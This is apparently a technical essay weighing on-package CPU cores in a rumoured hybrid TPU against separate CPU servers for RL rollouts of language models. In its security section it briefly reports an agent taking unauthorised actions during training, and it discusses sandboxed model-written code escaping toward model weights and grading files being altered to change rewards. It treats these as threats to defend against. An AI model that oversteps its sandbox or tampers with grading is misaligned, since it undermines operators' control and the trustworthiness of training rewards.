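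Nvidia changed the cores as well as the link in its next CPU, Vera. Wong and Patel report that Vera replaces Arm's core design with Nvidia's own, called Olympus, and that Nvidia claims twice Grace's performance. According to SiliconANGLE, the emphasis is on fast individual cores because some work has to happen in sequence between one GPU pass and the next.

### Two possible layouts for the reported hybrid TPU

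No source describes how Google would arrange the CPU cores, so the two layouts below are inferences from what a rollout needs and from existing chips.

The control-core layout would put a small CPU die with perhaps 8 to 16 cores in the package. These cores would handle the host's part of text generation, while the sandboxes would stay on other machines. Chung and colleagues consider fewer than 4 to 8 cores per GPU risky, so a single 8-core die like those in MI300A would be just enough if a TPU's host needs similar resources. The cores could share the HBM because their programs need only modest memory.

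The server-class layout would add a CPU die with perhaps 64 to 96 cores, which could run sandboxes and test suites as well. The die would need its own memory. DeepSeek's servers have about 8.3 GB per core, and at that ratio 96 cores would need about 800 GB, over four times Ironwood's HBM. Connecting that much memory would take up space at the edge of the package, which the HBM and the links to other TPUs also need. Vera uses eight memory controllers to connect its memory, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*.

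| Need | Control-core layout | Server-class layout |
|---|---|---|
| Launch steps and schedule requests | Yes, if the cores are fast | Yes, if the cores are fast |
| Store idle KV caches outside HBM | Only with a discrete host CPU or extra memory | Yes, in the CPU's own memory |
| Run sandboxes | A few light ones at most | Yes |
| Handle bursts of compiling and testing | No | Yes |
| Replace the discrete host CPU | Possibly | Probably |

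Heat would be a problem for the server-class layout. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran ran most of their MI300A tests with a 550-watt limit for the whole chip. Arm's 128-core Phoenix server CPU is designed for 250 to 350 watts alone, according to Wong and Patel. A server-class die could therefore force the TPU to run more slowly when both were busy, unless Google provided more power and cooling for the package.

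Security would also be harder. Sandboxes would run model-written code beside the memory that holds the model's weights. Memory protection should keep that code from reading the weights, but Wong and Patel note that the Spectre and Meltdown flaws of 2018 let programs on a shared CPU core infer each other's data. If the package had only control cores, the sandboxes could stay on other machines.

A middle option is 24 CPU cores per accelerator, the same number as in MI300A. In the earlier example with 128 coding attempts and 32 accelerators, the sandboxes needed at most 16 cores per accelerator, and the host's work adds 8. AMD gave up a quarter of the GPU's compute units to fit those cores. Google might lose less from the same trade in a TPU for rollouts than in one for training, because memory speed usually limits text generation during rollouts.

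In the June reports about Triggerfish, the CPU tile that FundaAI described would need only control cores, while Kuo's "simulation die" sounds closer to the server-class layout. If Google publishes a specification, the memory attached to the CPU cores may be as informative as the number of cores, because cores with only HBM could not hold many sandboxes.

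## How much faster could a training run become?

A closer link between CPU and accelerator shortens only the time that a run spends waiting for that link. Training a coding agent involves almost no such waiting, so moving the same CPU cores into the accelerator's package would hardly shorten it. The gain could be larger for small models in fast simulators, and for runs that often move KV caches in and out of HBM.

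Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it becomes faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the share of the original time that the change affects, k is the speedup of that share, and S is the speedup of the whole job. If a change makes 20% of a job ten times as fast, S = 1 / (0.8 + 0.2/10) = 1.22. Even if that 20% took no time at all, S would be only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. S can never exceed 1 / (1 − f), so the size of the affected share matters more than the speed of the new hardware.

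### A coding run

The coding run that Gao and colleagues measured took 366 seconds per step. If its sandboxes had run on CPU cores in the accelerator's own server, moving a megabyte between the cores and the accelerator would have taken about 16 microseconds over PCIe 5.0 and at least 1 microsecond over a link rated at 900 GB per second. At one megabyte per turn, the faster link would have saved at most 15 microseconds per turn, or 0.75 milliseconds over 50 turns. These savings don't add up across attempts, because the attempts run at the same time.

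The table shows the most that the step could gain if different parts of it disappeared completely.

| Part removed | Share of the step (f) | Highest possible speedup | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages over PCIe, 50 turns of 1 MB | 0.0002% | 1.000002 times | A shorter link |
| Messages over the network, 50 turns at 0.02 s | 0.3% | 1.003 times | Sandboxes in the accelerator's server |
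| Unattributed overheads | 8% | 1.09 times | Unknown |
| Environment start-up | 15% | 1.18 times | Mostly image caches and a better network |
| Start-up and overheads together | 23% | 1.30 times | Several changes at once |

A shorter link does not eliminate image downloads, the main obstacle to making the run 1.18 times as fast. In the *Readie* test, downloading and extracting files took about 86% of a sandbox's start-up time. If the same proportion applied here, the rest of start-up would be 14% of start-up's 15% share, or about 2% of the step, and removing it would make the run 1.02 times as fast.

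Speeding up the host CPU's work during text generation could also shorten a training run. *TaxBreak* found that faster host CPUs cut total response time by up to 14%. Generation took 54% of the coding step, so the same saving would remove 0.54 × 0.14 = 7.6% of the step and make the run 1.08 times as fast. This is a best case, and the gain would come from faster CPU cores rather than from placing them closer to the TPU.

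*FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes a newer and much longer run with similar results, in which Snowflake trained a 125-billion-parameter model on coding tasks. Twenty-four GPUs generated text and eight more updated the weights. A step took 22.4 minutes on average. Each group of four generating GPUs had room for 112 attempts, but only about 77 were generating at any moment. The other attempts were waiting for a command to finish in their sandbox.

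If every command had finished instantly, all 112 attempts could have generated text at once instead of 77, a 45% increase, but the GPUs' output would have risen by less. Before the run, Yao and He replayed recorded attempts with different numbers per GPU. Going from 17.5 to 26 attempts per GPU, a 49% increase, raised output by only 16%, from 943 to 1,091 tokens per second. At 35 attempts, output fell to 788. The live run would have gone from about 19 generating attempts per GPU to 28, so its output would probably have risen by no more than 16%. Even that gain would require commands to take no time to run, and a shorter link would not make them run faster.

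### Moving new weights

Gao and colleagues moved 61 GB of weights across the network in 9.4 seconds. The same transfer would take about 1 second over PCIe 5.0 and 0.14 seconds over Grace Hopper's link.

Suppose the weights cross the network and then PCIe, with no overlap. The transfer takes 9.4 + 1.0 = 10.4 seconds. With the faster link it takes 9.4 + 0.1 = 9.5 seconds, so the transfer is 1.09 times as fast and the step is about 0.9 seconds shorter.

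The network's nominal speed was not the main limit either. At 400 gigabits per second, sending 61 GB should take 1.2 seconds, but even a model a quarter of that size took 5.5 seconds. This suggests that much of the time went to work other than sending data.

*WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) explains where such delays come from. The training and text-generation programs divide the same model among their accelerators in different ways, and may store the same numbers in a different order or format. The system has to work out where each piece goes and convert it if needed. Many systems avoid this by sending every generating machine a full copy of the model, including parts it doesn't need. According to *fabric-lib* (2025), existing systems also tend to gather the weights on one training GPU first, so a single network card limits the speed of the whole transfer.

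Both projects fix this in software by letting many accelerators send their own pieces of the weights directly to the accelerators that need them. In one production run at Meta, Jiang and colleagues saw GPUs stall on weight transfers for up to 27% of the time, so removing the stalls would make that run up to 1 / 0.73 = 1.37 times as fast. In separate tests, their software cut the average stall by a factor of up to 42 compared with an open-source system. The same reduction would make the production run up to 1 / (0.73 + 0.27/42) = 1.36 times as fast. On-package CPU cores would add little to this speedup, because the accelerators send the weights to each other.

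### Small policies and fast simulators

Link delay takes up a much larger share of the time when the policy and the environment each take only microseconds to run. This was usual before language models, when reinforcement learning was mostly used to train small neural networks to play games or control simulated robots.

*Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, Kroiss and colleagues, 2021) describes two systems, Sebulba and Anakin, that DeepMind used to run such training on TPUs. Sebulba ran the environments on the TPU's host CPU. The CPU advanced every game in a batch by one step and sent the resulting images to the TPU, which chose the next actions. Some of the host's eight TPU cores chose actions while the rest updated the policy. Anakin ran the environment on the TPU itself, so the host only had to schedule the program.

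Sebulba's machines had plenty of CPU cores, in host CPUs separate from the TPUs. *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2020) used machines with 56 CPU cores for eight TPU cores, or 14 for each two-core TPU chip. With eight TPU cores, Hessel and colleagues processed 200,000 Atari frames per second. With 2,048 TPU cores and their hosts, they processed 43 million frames per second and solved Pong in less than a minute.

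A worked example shows how much a closer link could help. *ReForge* (2026) includes a video streaming simulator that runs 172,000 steps per second on one CPU core, or about 6 microseconds per step. Suppose a tiny policy needs 10 microseconds on the accelerator, and each handover between the two processors takes 2.4 microseconds, about as long as a normal GPU launch. One cycle then takes 6 + 10 + 2 × 2.4 = 20.8 microseconds, and handovers take up 23% of it. If shared memory cut each handover to 0.6 microseconds, as estimated earlier for MI300A, then k = 4 and S = 1 / (0.77 + 0.23/4) = 1.21, so the cycle would run about 21% faster.

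That 21% gain assumes one simulator and one policy taking turns, which no efficient system does. If 28 CPU cores advance 1,000 simulators before each handover, the simulation takes about 214 microseconds and the full cycle about 229. The faster handover still saves 3.6 microseconds, but the gain falls to about 2%. This calculation leaves out the extra data moved in larger batches.

A larger policy also reduces the gain. Hessel and colleagues trained a simple agent on 200 million Atari frames in about an hour with eight TPU cores. An agent that searched through possible future moves before each action needed nine hours on 16 cores for the same number of frames, or 18 times as much TPU time. The games took no more CPU work, so the simulator and the link accounted for a much smaller share of the training time. That share is smaller still for a language model that writes hundreds of tokens before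 each command.

### Simulation on the accelerator

Anakin removed the handover. Its environments are written in JAX, a library for numerical computing, and Google's XLA compiler combines the environment, the policy and the update into one TPU program, so no data has to cross to the host during training. With small networks and simple grid worlds, Anakin ran 5 million steps per second on the eight TPU cores that Google then offered for free.

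Researchers now use this approach widely for robots. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes training four-legged robots with the physics, the learning and the rest of the experiment all on one GPU, which removes the overhead of communicating with the CPU. *FALCON-S* (2026), a flight simulator for aircraft that fly just above a surface, runs 19.5 million steps per second with 16,384 simulated aircraft on a GPU, compared with 10,000 steps per second on a 16-core CPU. The gap is partly because the CPU version uses ordinary Python. With the GPU simulator, simulation takes less than 10% of training time, and updating the policy takes most of the rest.

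Translating a simulator into accelerator code used to take months of specialist work. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had coding agents do it and tested the new versions against the originals. Pong went from 4.5 million steps per second on a CPU to 140 million on a GPU. Slow environments typically take up 50% to 90% of training time. With a 200-million-parameter policy, the translated single-agent environments took up 4% or less, so speeding them up further could make training at most 1.04 times as fast.

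Karten and colleagues say the method works best when the environment's state has a fixed size and its behaviour is reproducible, and that network calls or unpredictable memory use may need extra engineering. They kept a Game Boy emulator on the CPU because it has to imitate the original hardware cycle by cycle, and training with their version was only 1.5 times as fast as before. A coding sandbox suits the method even less because it runs compilers, package managers and whatever program the model writes, so nobody can translate it into a fixed set of array operations in advance.

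Accelerators also run simulators efficiently only when they run many copies at once. In the *ReForge* tests, one step on the GPU took about 3.4 milliseconds whether it advanced a few copies or 65,536, because most of that time went on launching small operations. The GPU needed about 1,000 copies to match one CPU core and 16,384 to match the whole 24-core processor.

Even for robots, simulation on the CPU can still match or beat simulation on the GPU. In *UniLab*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the physics on an AMD desktop processor and the learning on an Nvidia GPU. When they used a method that makes physics and learning wait for each other, training took 109 to 121 minutes, about the same as on a system that did everything on the GPU. With methods that let both run at the same time, training was 3 to 10 times as fast as on existing GPU-based systems, partly because physics on the GPU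 competes with learning for the same hardware. The CPU cores were valuable in this experiment even though they were in a separate package from the GPU, and an ordinary connection between the two was enough.

Google is also interested in environments that are themselves neural networks. Gupta and Mugazambi say the company designed its eighth-generation TPUs to train and serve world models such as Genie 3, which simulate worlds for agents to practise in. Running such an environment is mostly matrix arithmetic, so it is better suited to the accelerator and would make little use of on-package CPU cores.

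### What asynchronous training hides

Amdahl's law assumes that the parts of a job run one after another. When they overlap, f should include only the time the accelerators spend waiting. Asynchronous training makes that time much shorter.

In the *UniLab* experiments, one learning cycle took 136 milliseconds on a server with an A100 GPU. Copying the data from the CPU to the GPU took 3.13 milliseconds, about 2% of the cycle if the GPU had to wait for it. But Jia and colleagues prepared each batch while the GPU was still working on the previous one, so the GPU waited only 0.055 milliseconds, or 0.04% of the cycle. An infinitely fast link would therefore make training only 1.0004 times as fast. Reorganising the software had already cut the cycle from 211 milliseconds to 136.

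Asynchronous training also reduces the time that faster weight transfers could save. When Gao and colleagues sent a 32-billion-parameter model from one cluster to another over Ethernet, the transfers took 157 seconds in total. An instant transfer would save all 157 seconds in synchronous training, but only 9.6 seconds in their asynchronous system, because text generation continued during the rest of the transfer time.

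Some delays can also matter more when rollouts and training run side by side on separate accelerators, because a step then lasts as long as the slower of the two. Zhu and colleagues found that rollouts took 4.5 to 5.7 times as long as training, so the training GPUs had to wait for data. Removing any delay from the rollouts would have shortened the step, but faster training would not have. In the 366-second example, everything except training took 282 seconds. If training ran alongside it, start-up would take 55 of those 282 seconds, or 20% of the step instead of 15%. Eliminating start-up could then make the step up to 1.24 times as fast, compared with 1.18 times without the overlap.

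That ceiling applies only if the accelerators are idle while sandboxes start or run commands. A second kind of overlap avoids this by having the accelerator generate text for one attempt while another is paused. Sebulba used this kind of overlap in 2021. It ran several threads for each TPU core that chose actions, so the CPU could advance one batch of games while the TPU core chose actions for another.

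Some training systems for language models keep each attempt's place in the batch while its tools run. *VenusRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) profiled a coding workload run this way and found that, on average, only 76.5% of the places were generating text. Systems that release the place during a tool call can give it to another attempt. When they do, a faster environment or link saves much less accelerator time.

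Filling the gaps while attempts wait for the environment requires keeping more unfinished attempts in progress, each with its own KV cache. Once HBM is full, the system may evict a paused attempt's cache to make room for others, and the accelerator has to recompute it when the attempt resumes. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of cached text that could be reused fell sharply as a result. Filling the gaps can therefore create a need for more memory and a fast way to move caches.

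### When closer coupling would matter

Moving KV caches to CPU memory is the most plausible way for a closer link to speed up language-model training. It helps only if the pause during a tool call lasts longer than the round trip, which takes 2 × cache size ÷ bandwidth. *SAGA* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a cache size of 10.7 GB for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a conversation of about 32,000 tokens. The round trip for that cache takes about 334 milliseconds over PCIe 5.0 and 48 milliseconds over Grace Hopper's link at its nominal speed. The table compares those times with the median tool-call times from *SAGA*.

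| Tool | Median call | Fits over PCIe 5.0? | Fits over Grace Hopper's link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File operation | 45 ms | No | No |
| Database query | 120 ms | No | Yes |
| Code execution | 180 ms | No | Yes |
| Web or API call | 850 ms | Yes | Yes |

For pauses of about 50 to 330 milliseconds, only the faster link can move the cache out and back in time, and both limits rise with the length of the conversation. *Idleness is Relative* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found median conversation lengths of 98,000 to 124,000 tokens in records of coding agents. At 100,000 tokens, the same Llama model's cache would take about 1 second for the round trip over PCIe and 0.15 seconds over the faster link. However, newer designs shrink the cache. In the model that Yao and He trained, 36 of the 48 layers use a form of attention whose stored state does not grow with the conversation.

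Short pauses may also cause little of the memory waste from idle caches. Between 44% and 72% of the pauses that Xia and colleagues examined lasted no more than 2 seconds, but the longer ones made up 99% of the total pause time. PCIe is fast enough for nearly all of the longer pauses. The records come from software developers at work and include waits for a person to reply, so short pauses probably make up a larger share in training.

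A rough calculation shows how much the link could add in an unfavourable case. Guo and colleagues found that an older version of vLLM spent 38% of its time on coding agents recomputing caches that it had discarded during tool calls. According to Xia and colleagues, reloading a long cache from CPU memory is several times cheaper than recomputing it. Suppose it is five times as fast over PCIe, and therefore 35 times as fast over a link with seven times the bandwidth:

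- With PCIe, S = 1 / (0.62 + 0.38/5) = 1.44.
- With the faster link, S = 1 / (0.62 + 0.38/35) = 1.59.

The faster link makes the system about 10% faster than PCIe does. However, Guo and colleagues cut recomputation to 8% of the time just by keeping the right caches in HBM. With recomputation at 8%, the same calculation makes the system only 1.5% faster with the faster link than with PCIe. The difference is even smaller if the accelerator can serve other attempts while caches reload.

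Asynchronous training adds another reason to move caches, because each weight update interrupts attempts that are still running. Gao and colleagues recompute those attempts' caches with the new weights. DeepSeek instead saves the old caches as the model generates text and reuses them after the update, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Reloading 4.7 GB for each of 128 attempts, spread over 32 accelerators, would take about 0.3 seconds over PCIe and 0.04 seconds over the faster link. The difference is less than 0.1% of a 366-second step.

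A closer link would bring a noticeable gain only if the attempts need more cache than HBM can hold, their pauses often last only tenths of a second, and the accelerator has too little other work to stay busy during the transfers. The CPU's memory also needs free space, which *DualPath* (2026) says is scarce during rollouts because systems already use it to store reward models and training data such as optimizer states. Outside language models, a closer link would help most with a tiny policy whose simulator has to stay on the CPU and can't run in large batches.

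## When are separate CPU servers the better choice?

Separate CPU servers suit most sandboxes better than on-package CPU cores, because operators can add, share, isolate and replace the servers without touching the accelerators. The network adds little delay. In the coding run that Gao and colleagues measured, messages over 50 turns would take about one second of a 366-second step. On-package cores make more sense for a small, steady part of the work, especially if Google already includes them to control the TPU.

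### One ratio for very different tasks

Designers have to choose the number of CPU cores in a package before they know which tasks it will run. Math problems need almost no cores for their environments, while compiling a large program can keep several busy. The mix of tasks can also vary within one run. In a week-long production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, Gao and colleagues saw the average number of turns per task range from 1 to 48. In each step, the attempt with the most turns had over 40 times as many as the average attempt.

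Suppose a company has 1,000 accelerators, each with 16 on-package CPU cores for sandboxes, and runs three kinds of job. The figures are invented.

| Job | Accelerators | Cores needed | Cores in their packages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 600 | 0 | 9,600 | 9,600 idle |
| Light coding | 300 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 3,600 idle |
| Heavy compiling and testing | 100 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 2,400 missing |

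The packages contain 16,000 cores, about three times the 5,200 that the jobs need, yet the heavy job is still 2,400 cores short. A shared pool of 5,200 cores would be enough for all three jobs. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a paper from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, gives this kind of flexibility as a reason for separating sandboxes from training hardware. It describes running each task's tools in a separate container so that the two can scale independently.

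The heavy job could borrow the idle cores over the network. But they would then be an ordinary CPU pool spread across TPU packages, and the job would not benefit from the short link within each package.

A better reply is to put fewer cores in each package and use them only for the base load, the demand that is nearly always present. With four cores per package for sandboxes, the light coding job would need no other servers, and the heavy job would get 400 cores from its packages and 3,600 from a pool. The 2,400 cores beside the mathematics accelerators would still be idle, but that matters less if Google has already paid for them as part of the TPU's control system.

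Idle CPU capacity is also cheap compared with accelerators. *Sandman*, from a team at Amazon, estimates that sandboxes for three groups of coding runs cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs, at list prices. If half of that capacity were unnecessary, the wasted spending would equal at most 2% of the GPU bill. Doubling a separate CPU pool would add at most 4% to the GPU bill. An idle on-package core could be more expensive than an idle server core if it takes power, area or HBM away from the matrix units.

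### How many sandboxes fit beside one TPU?

Nvidia sells a rack of CPUs for this work. The company says the rack has 256 Vera CPUs with a total of 22,528 cores and can run more than 22,500 environments at once, or about one per core. Nvidia recommends 200 TB of memory per rack, or about 9 GB per environment. The rack can hold up to 384 TB (1.5 TB per CPU), or about 17 GB per environment.

Gao and colleagues' coding run used 32 GPUs for 128 attempts, so each accelerator would need to host four sandboxes. Those sandboxes and the host's own work would need up to 24 cores per accelerator by the earlier estimate, so a few dozen on-package CPU cores could handle the processing.

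Memory is harder to provide. Four sandboxes with 17 GB each need 68 GB. The TPU 8i has 288 GB of HBM (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026, *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*), so the sandboxes would take almost a quarter of it unless the package had other memory. There would be room for them in this run, because its 8-billion-parameter model needs about 15 GB and its four KV caches of 4.7 GB need another 19 GB. Larger models and longer conversations would leave much less room.

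Other runs have more attempts per accelerator. The table applies the same assumptions to three of them, counting all the GPUs in each run. The lower core count is based on DeepSeek's peak density of about 13 sandboxes per core, and the higher one on four cores per sandbox.

| Run | Attempts per GPU | CPU cores per GPU | Memory at 0.66 GB each | Memory at 9 GB each | Memory at 17 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
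| Gao and colleagues, 32 GPUs | 4 | 0.3 to 16 | 3 GB | 36 GB | 68 GB |
| *Sandman*, 16 GPUs | 8 | 0.6 to 32 | 5 GB | 72 GB | 136 GB |
| Yao and He, 32 GPUs | 21 | 1.6 to 84 | 14 GB | 189 GB | 357 GB |

The memory columns differ because developers reserve far more than sandboxes normally use. DeepSeek's servers have 0.66 GB per sandbox at peak. The *Sandman* team usually reserved 8 GiB and two virtual CPUs for each sandbox, but a sample of 198 sandboxes used an average of only 1.9% of the reserved memory and 10.5% of the reserved CPU time. With tight management, sandboxes might take only 1% to 5% of a TPU 8i's HBM. In the third example, a developer who reserved 17 GB for each sandbox would run out of HBM before loading the model.

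Small groups of sandboxes need more spare capacity per sandbox than large ones. Suppose each sandbox is busy 10% of the time, independently of the others, and uses four cores when busy. A package with four sandboxes and eight cores has enough cores 99.6% of the time, because it falls short only when three or more sandboxes are busy. A thousand such packages would have 8,000 cores. If the same 4,000 sandboxes shared one pool, an average of 400 would be busy, with a standard deviation of about 19. The pool would need about 1,800 cores, enough for 451 busy sandboxes, to meet demand 99.6% of the time. That is less than a quarter as many cores, though the saving would be smaller in practice because many sandboxes start or run tests together.

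The discrete host CPUs that Google already uses could also handle a base load, so Google doesn't need on-package CPU cores to run a few sandboxes near each TPU. Ironwood's host has 240 GB of memory per TPU, so the 68 GB in the first example would fit there without using any HBM. The TPU 8i's Axion hosts have an estimated 36 or 48 cores per TPU, which should cover the 24 cores that the sandboxes and the host's own work would need.

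### Bursts of demand

Training jobs often create many sandboxes at once. When two of Amazon's runs started together, they requested 132 sandboxes in one second, compared with an average of 1.8 per second across that group of runs. Huang and colleagues report that a single DeepSeek job can request up to 32,000. At four per accelerator, those sandboxes would occupy 8,000 accelerators. Ten CPU servers could hold them at 3,200 containers per server, a density DeepSeek has reached.

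A pool of CPU servers can also extend beyond one data centre. When DeepSeek's own servers are more than 80% busy, the platform sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines. In one unit of the platform, 200 of these machines absorb about 30% of the overflow at peak. The team behind Beam, another language model, needed sandbox capacity from several locations and providers, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A CPU that has to sit beside the accelerator could not meet that demand.

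On-package CPU cores could still fit into such a system. DeepSeek already runs a steady load on its own servers and sends peaks to the cloud. Google could similarly keep a steady load in the TPU packages and send the rest to CPU servers. But every extra location needs access to the files its tasks need. DeepSeek sends a container to the cloud only if all its image data is in a 30 TB collection already copied there, which covers 70% of container tasks.

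Spreading sandboxes across many packages would also make image downloads less efficient. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, so a CPU server that runs all of them can download the task's image once and reuse it. With four sandboxes per package, eight attempts would need at least two copies of the image. But pools of CPU servers can't fully exploit this reuse. *Sandman* reports that when too many new sandboxes went to the same servers, some failed to get a network address promptly, so they are now spread out.

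### Why RollArt's separate pools were faster

Gao and colleagues' RollArt system uses different hardware for each stage. Training and tasks with a lot of prefill run on Nvidia's H800 GPUs. Tasks dominated by decoding run on H20 GPUs, which have 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed but about 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. One CPU cluster runs the SWE-bench sandboxes, and another runs the remaining environments. A serverless platform, which assigns machines to a job only while it has work, computes the rewards.

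Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on a mixture of tasks and compared RollArt with three other designs. Training steps were 2.05, 1.35 and 1.31 times as fast with RollArt as with the others. Its GPUs also cost about 17% less per hour because some were cheaper H20s.

| Comparison system | How it coordinates rollouts and training | RollArt's speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Training waits for the whole batch | 2.05 times |
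| One step behind | Training uses the previous batch while the next one runs | 1.35 times |
| AReaL, reimplemented | Asynchronous, with a version limit only at the start of each attempt | 1.31 times |

Much of the largest speedup came from asynchronous training, because the one-step-behind system was 1.52 times as fast as the synchronous one (2.05 / 1.35). Most of the rest came from matching tasks to suitable GPUs. In a separate test with roughly equal hardware costs, a mixture of H800s and H20s completed steps 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as H800s alone.

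None of these comparisons isolates the effect of putting the CPUs on separate servers. Gao and colleagues built all three comparison systems in RollArt's code, and the systems differed from RollArt mainly in how they scheduled work and chose GPUs. The sandboxes probably ran on the same CPU clusters in every test. Nobody tested a version with sandboxes on the GPUs' host CPUs or in the accelerator's package, so the speedup of 1.31 to 2.05 times does not show that separate CPU servers are faster than either of those arrangements.

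RollArt also lets each attempt continue as soon as its own environment responds, instead of waiting for the slowest environment in a batch. This improvement would work wherever the CPUs were. With artificial delays averaging 10 seconds per turn, it made steps 1.23 to 2.27 times as fast, and the benefit grew as the delays became more variable.

The reward experiment gives better evidence for sharing hardware between jobs. On a 16-GPU cluster, Gao and colleagues first reserved four GPUs for a judge model, which left four for rollouts and eight for training. Moving the judge to the serverless platform freed its four GPUs and doubled the number available for rollouts, which cut the average rollout from 158 to 77 seconds. Average use of the reward GPUs rose from 6% to 88%. Sandboxes also work in bursts, so they could benefit from sharing CPUs.

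### CPU buildings and CPU shortages

Large AI companies already build CPU capacity at the scale of whole buildings. Wong and Patel describe Microsoft's Fairwater site for OpenAI, where a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster, a ratio of about 1 to 6. They expect the CPU share to rise because accelerators are improving faster than CPUs in performance per watt.

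A package with the same power ratio would be feasible. For example, a 1,000-watt accelerator would need about 160 watts of CPU. Operators can set the power limit of Nvidia's 88-core Vera between 250 and 450 watts, or roughly 3 to 5 watts per core, so 160 watts would be enough for about 30 to 60 cores. The ratio probably overstates the need, because part of Fairwater's 48 megawatts goes to storage and its CPUs also prepare and manage data. It is also an average for a whole site, so it is a poor guide to how much CPU power any one job needs.

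Fairwater shows that separate CPUs work at this scale. It is weaker evidence that they are better than CPU cores in the accelerator package, because most of the accelerators Microsoft could buy in large numbers had no on-package cores.

In February 2026, Wong and Patel reported that AI labs were running out of CPUs for reinforcement learning and were competing with cloud providers for ordinary x86 servers. Intel had unexpectedly run down its stock and was looking to raise prices. A shortage makes idle cores more wasteful, which favours pools that any job can use. Putting CPU cores on the package would not avoid the shortage, because somebody still has to manufacture the CPU dies. But it would guarantee TPU customers a certain number of cores with each accelerator, so they would not have to find servers for those cores separately.

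Google's own products use separate CPU servers. When Vahdat and Lohmeyer announced the TPU 8i for inference and reinforcement learning in April 2026, they recommended Axion machines for running agents and x86 machines for reward calculation and orchestration. They called these CPU services a necessary complement to TPUs and GPUs. Google may want to move some of this work into the TPU package later, but it already offered CPU capacity for reinforcement learning without such a chip.

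### Running untrusted code near the weights

Sandboxes run code written by a model that is still in training, so the operator has to assume some of it will be harmful. *Let It Flow* reports that an agent took unauthorised actions during its reinforcement learning. Separate CPU servers limit the damage if code escapes its sandbox, because the machine it reaches does not hold the model's weights.

DeepSeek runs its training programs on trusted GPU servers and its sandboxes on separate machines that may have access to outside networks. The two groups can communicate only through a gateway that handles requests to create sandboxes, run commands and return results. To reach the model weights, hostile code would have to escape its sandbox and then get through the gateway or find another route.

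On-package CPU cores would remove that network barrier if they both ran sandboxes and controlled the TPU. The operator would have to rely much more heavily on hardware memory protection to keep hostile code from reading the weights or sending instructions to the TPU. The risk would be greatest if the CPU and TPU shared memory, because the hardware would have to block the sandboxed code from memory that other programs need.

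The usual way to contain untrusted code is a stronger sandbox. Chang and colleagues use microVMs, but they still run the programs that manage the sandboxes on separate machines. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines for an extra layer of isolation. CPU cores in the TPU package could support both methods, but both use extra memory. If Google rented the TPU as a virtual machine, as it does with Ironwood, customers who wanted microVMs would also need support for running one virtual machine inside another.

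Stronger isolation can also make sandboxes more realistic. The Beam team first used gVisor, which puts a layer of software between a container and the host's kernel. Some complex tasks hit compatibility problems and subtle bugs, so the team moved them to microVMs, which reproduce Linux more faithfully. A CPU pool can offer both kinds of sandbox on suitable servers, whereas a TPU package with little memory might have room only for gVisor, the lighter of the two.

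Putting sandboxes on separate servers does not by itself make them secure. Amazon's sandboxes run as containers that share a kernel with other programs on the same server. *Sandman* reports that an unrelated program on the cluster could send commands to sandboxes, even those with blocked outgoing connections. Such a program could have changed the files in a grading sandbox and thus the reward. Every command now requires a password-like token, but *Sandman* still does not claim protection against a malicious program on the same server.

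### Container images for x86 and Arm

Separate CPU servers are the better choice when some tasks need x86 and others need Arm, because a sandbox's container image has to match the CPU's instruction set. A company can buy both kinds of server and send each task to the right one, whereas a TPU package would probably contain only one kind of CPU. NVIDIA emphasises that its Vera CPU runs existing Arm containers, but that does not help with a task whose image exists only for x86.

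Converting a large collection of container images to run on another type of processor would take a lot of work. In one week, DeepSeek's containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 sets of task files. Many Python scripts would work unchanged, but compiled libraries would need new versions, and some old projects may not build at all.

Developers would also have to check that the tests still give the right scores. Small changes in conditions can change scores even on the same type of processor. *Sandman* reports that 15 of 500 known solutions to coding tasks received different verdicts when tested under different conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic.

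Before training, *Sandman* checks that each task's known solution passes and that the unchanged program fails, which takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task. Checking 100,000 tasks would take 6,000 to 14,000 sandbox-hours, or about an hour with 10,000 sandboxes running at once. Repairing the images that failed would take much longer.

The strength of this objection depends on whose cores Google used. Arm cores would match Google's current Axion hosts, while x86 cores from AMD would run x86 images without conversion.

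### Heat, yield and repair

Putting CPUs in another rack keeps them from competing with the TPU for cooling, as on-package cores would. That competition would be mild with only a few sandboxes per TPU. In the *Sandman* traces, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model, so most of the package's power could go to text generation, and the TPU would need to slow down only when several test suites ran at once.

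An extra die also slightly reduces manufacturing yield, the share of finished packages that work. If a package has ten dies and each has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, about 90.4% of packages will work (0.99¹⁰). Adding an eleventh die for the CPU lowers this to 89.5%. Each failed package may waste working compute dies and expensive HBM. Manufacturers can limit other losses by testing CPU dies before assembly and switching off faulty cores.

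Ease of repair is a stronger argument for separate servers. If a CPU server fails, technicians can replace it while the accelerators keep working with other sandboxes. NVIDIA has also made Vera's memory easier to service by using detachable modules instead of chips soldered to the board. Technicians can't replace a single failed die inside a finished package the same way, so a serious fault in the CPU die could put the whole TPU out of use unless another CPU could take control of it.

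Separate CPU pools can also mix old and new hardware. Amazon ran its sandboxes on four types of CPU server from the fifth, sixth and eighth generations of its cloud machines. An operator can keep old CPUs for light tasks or buy faster ones before the next accelerator arrives. On-package CPU cores would stay with the same TPU for its whole working life.

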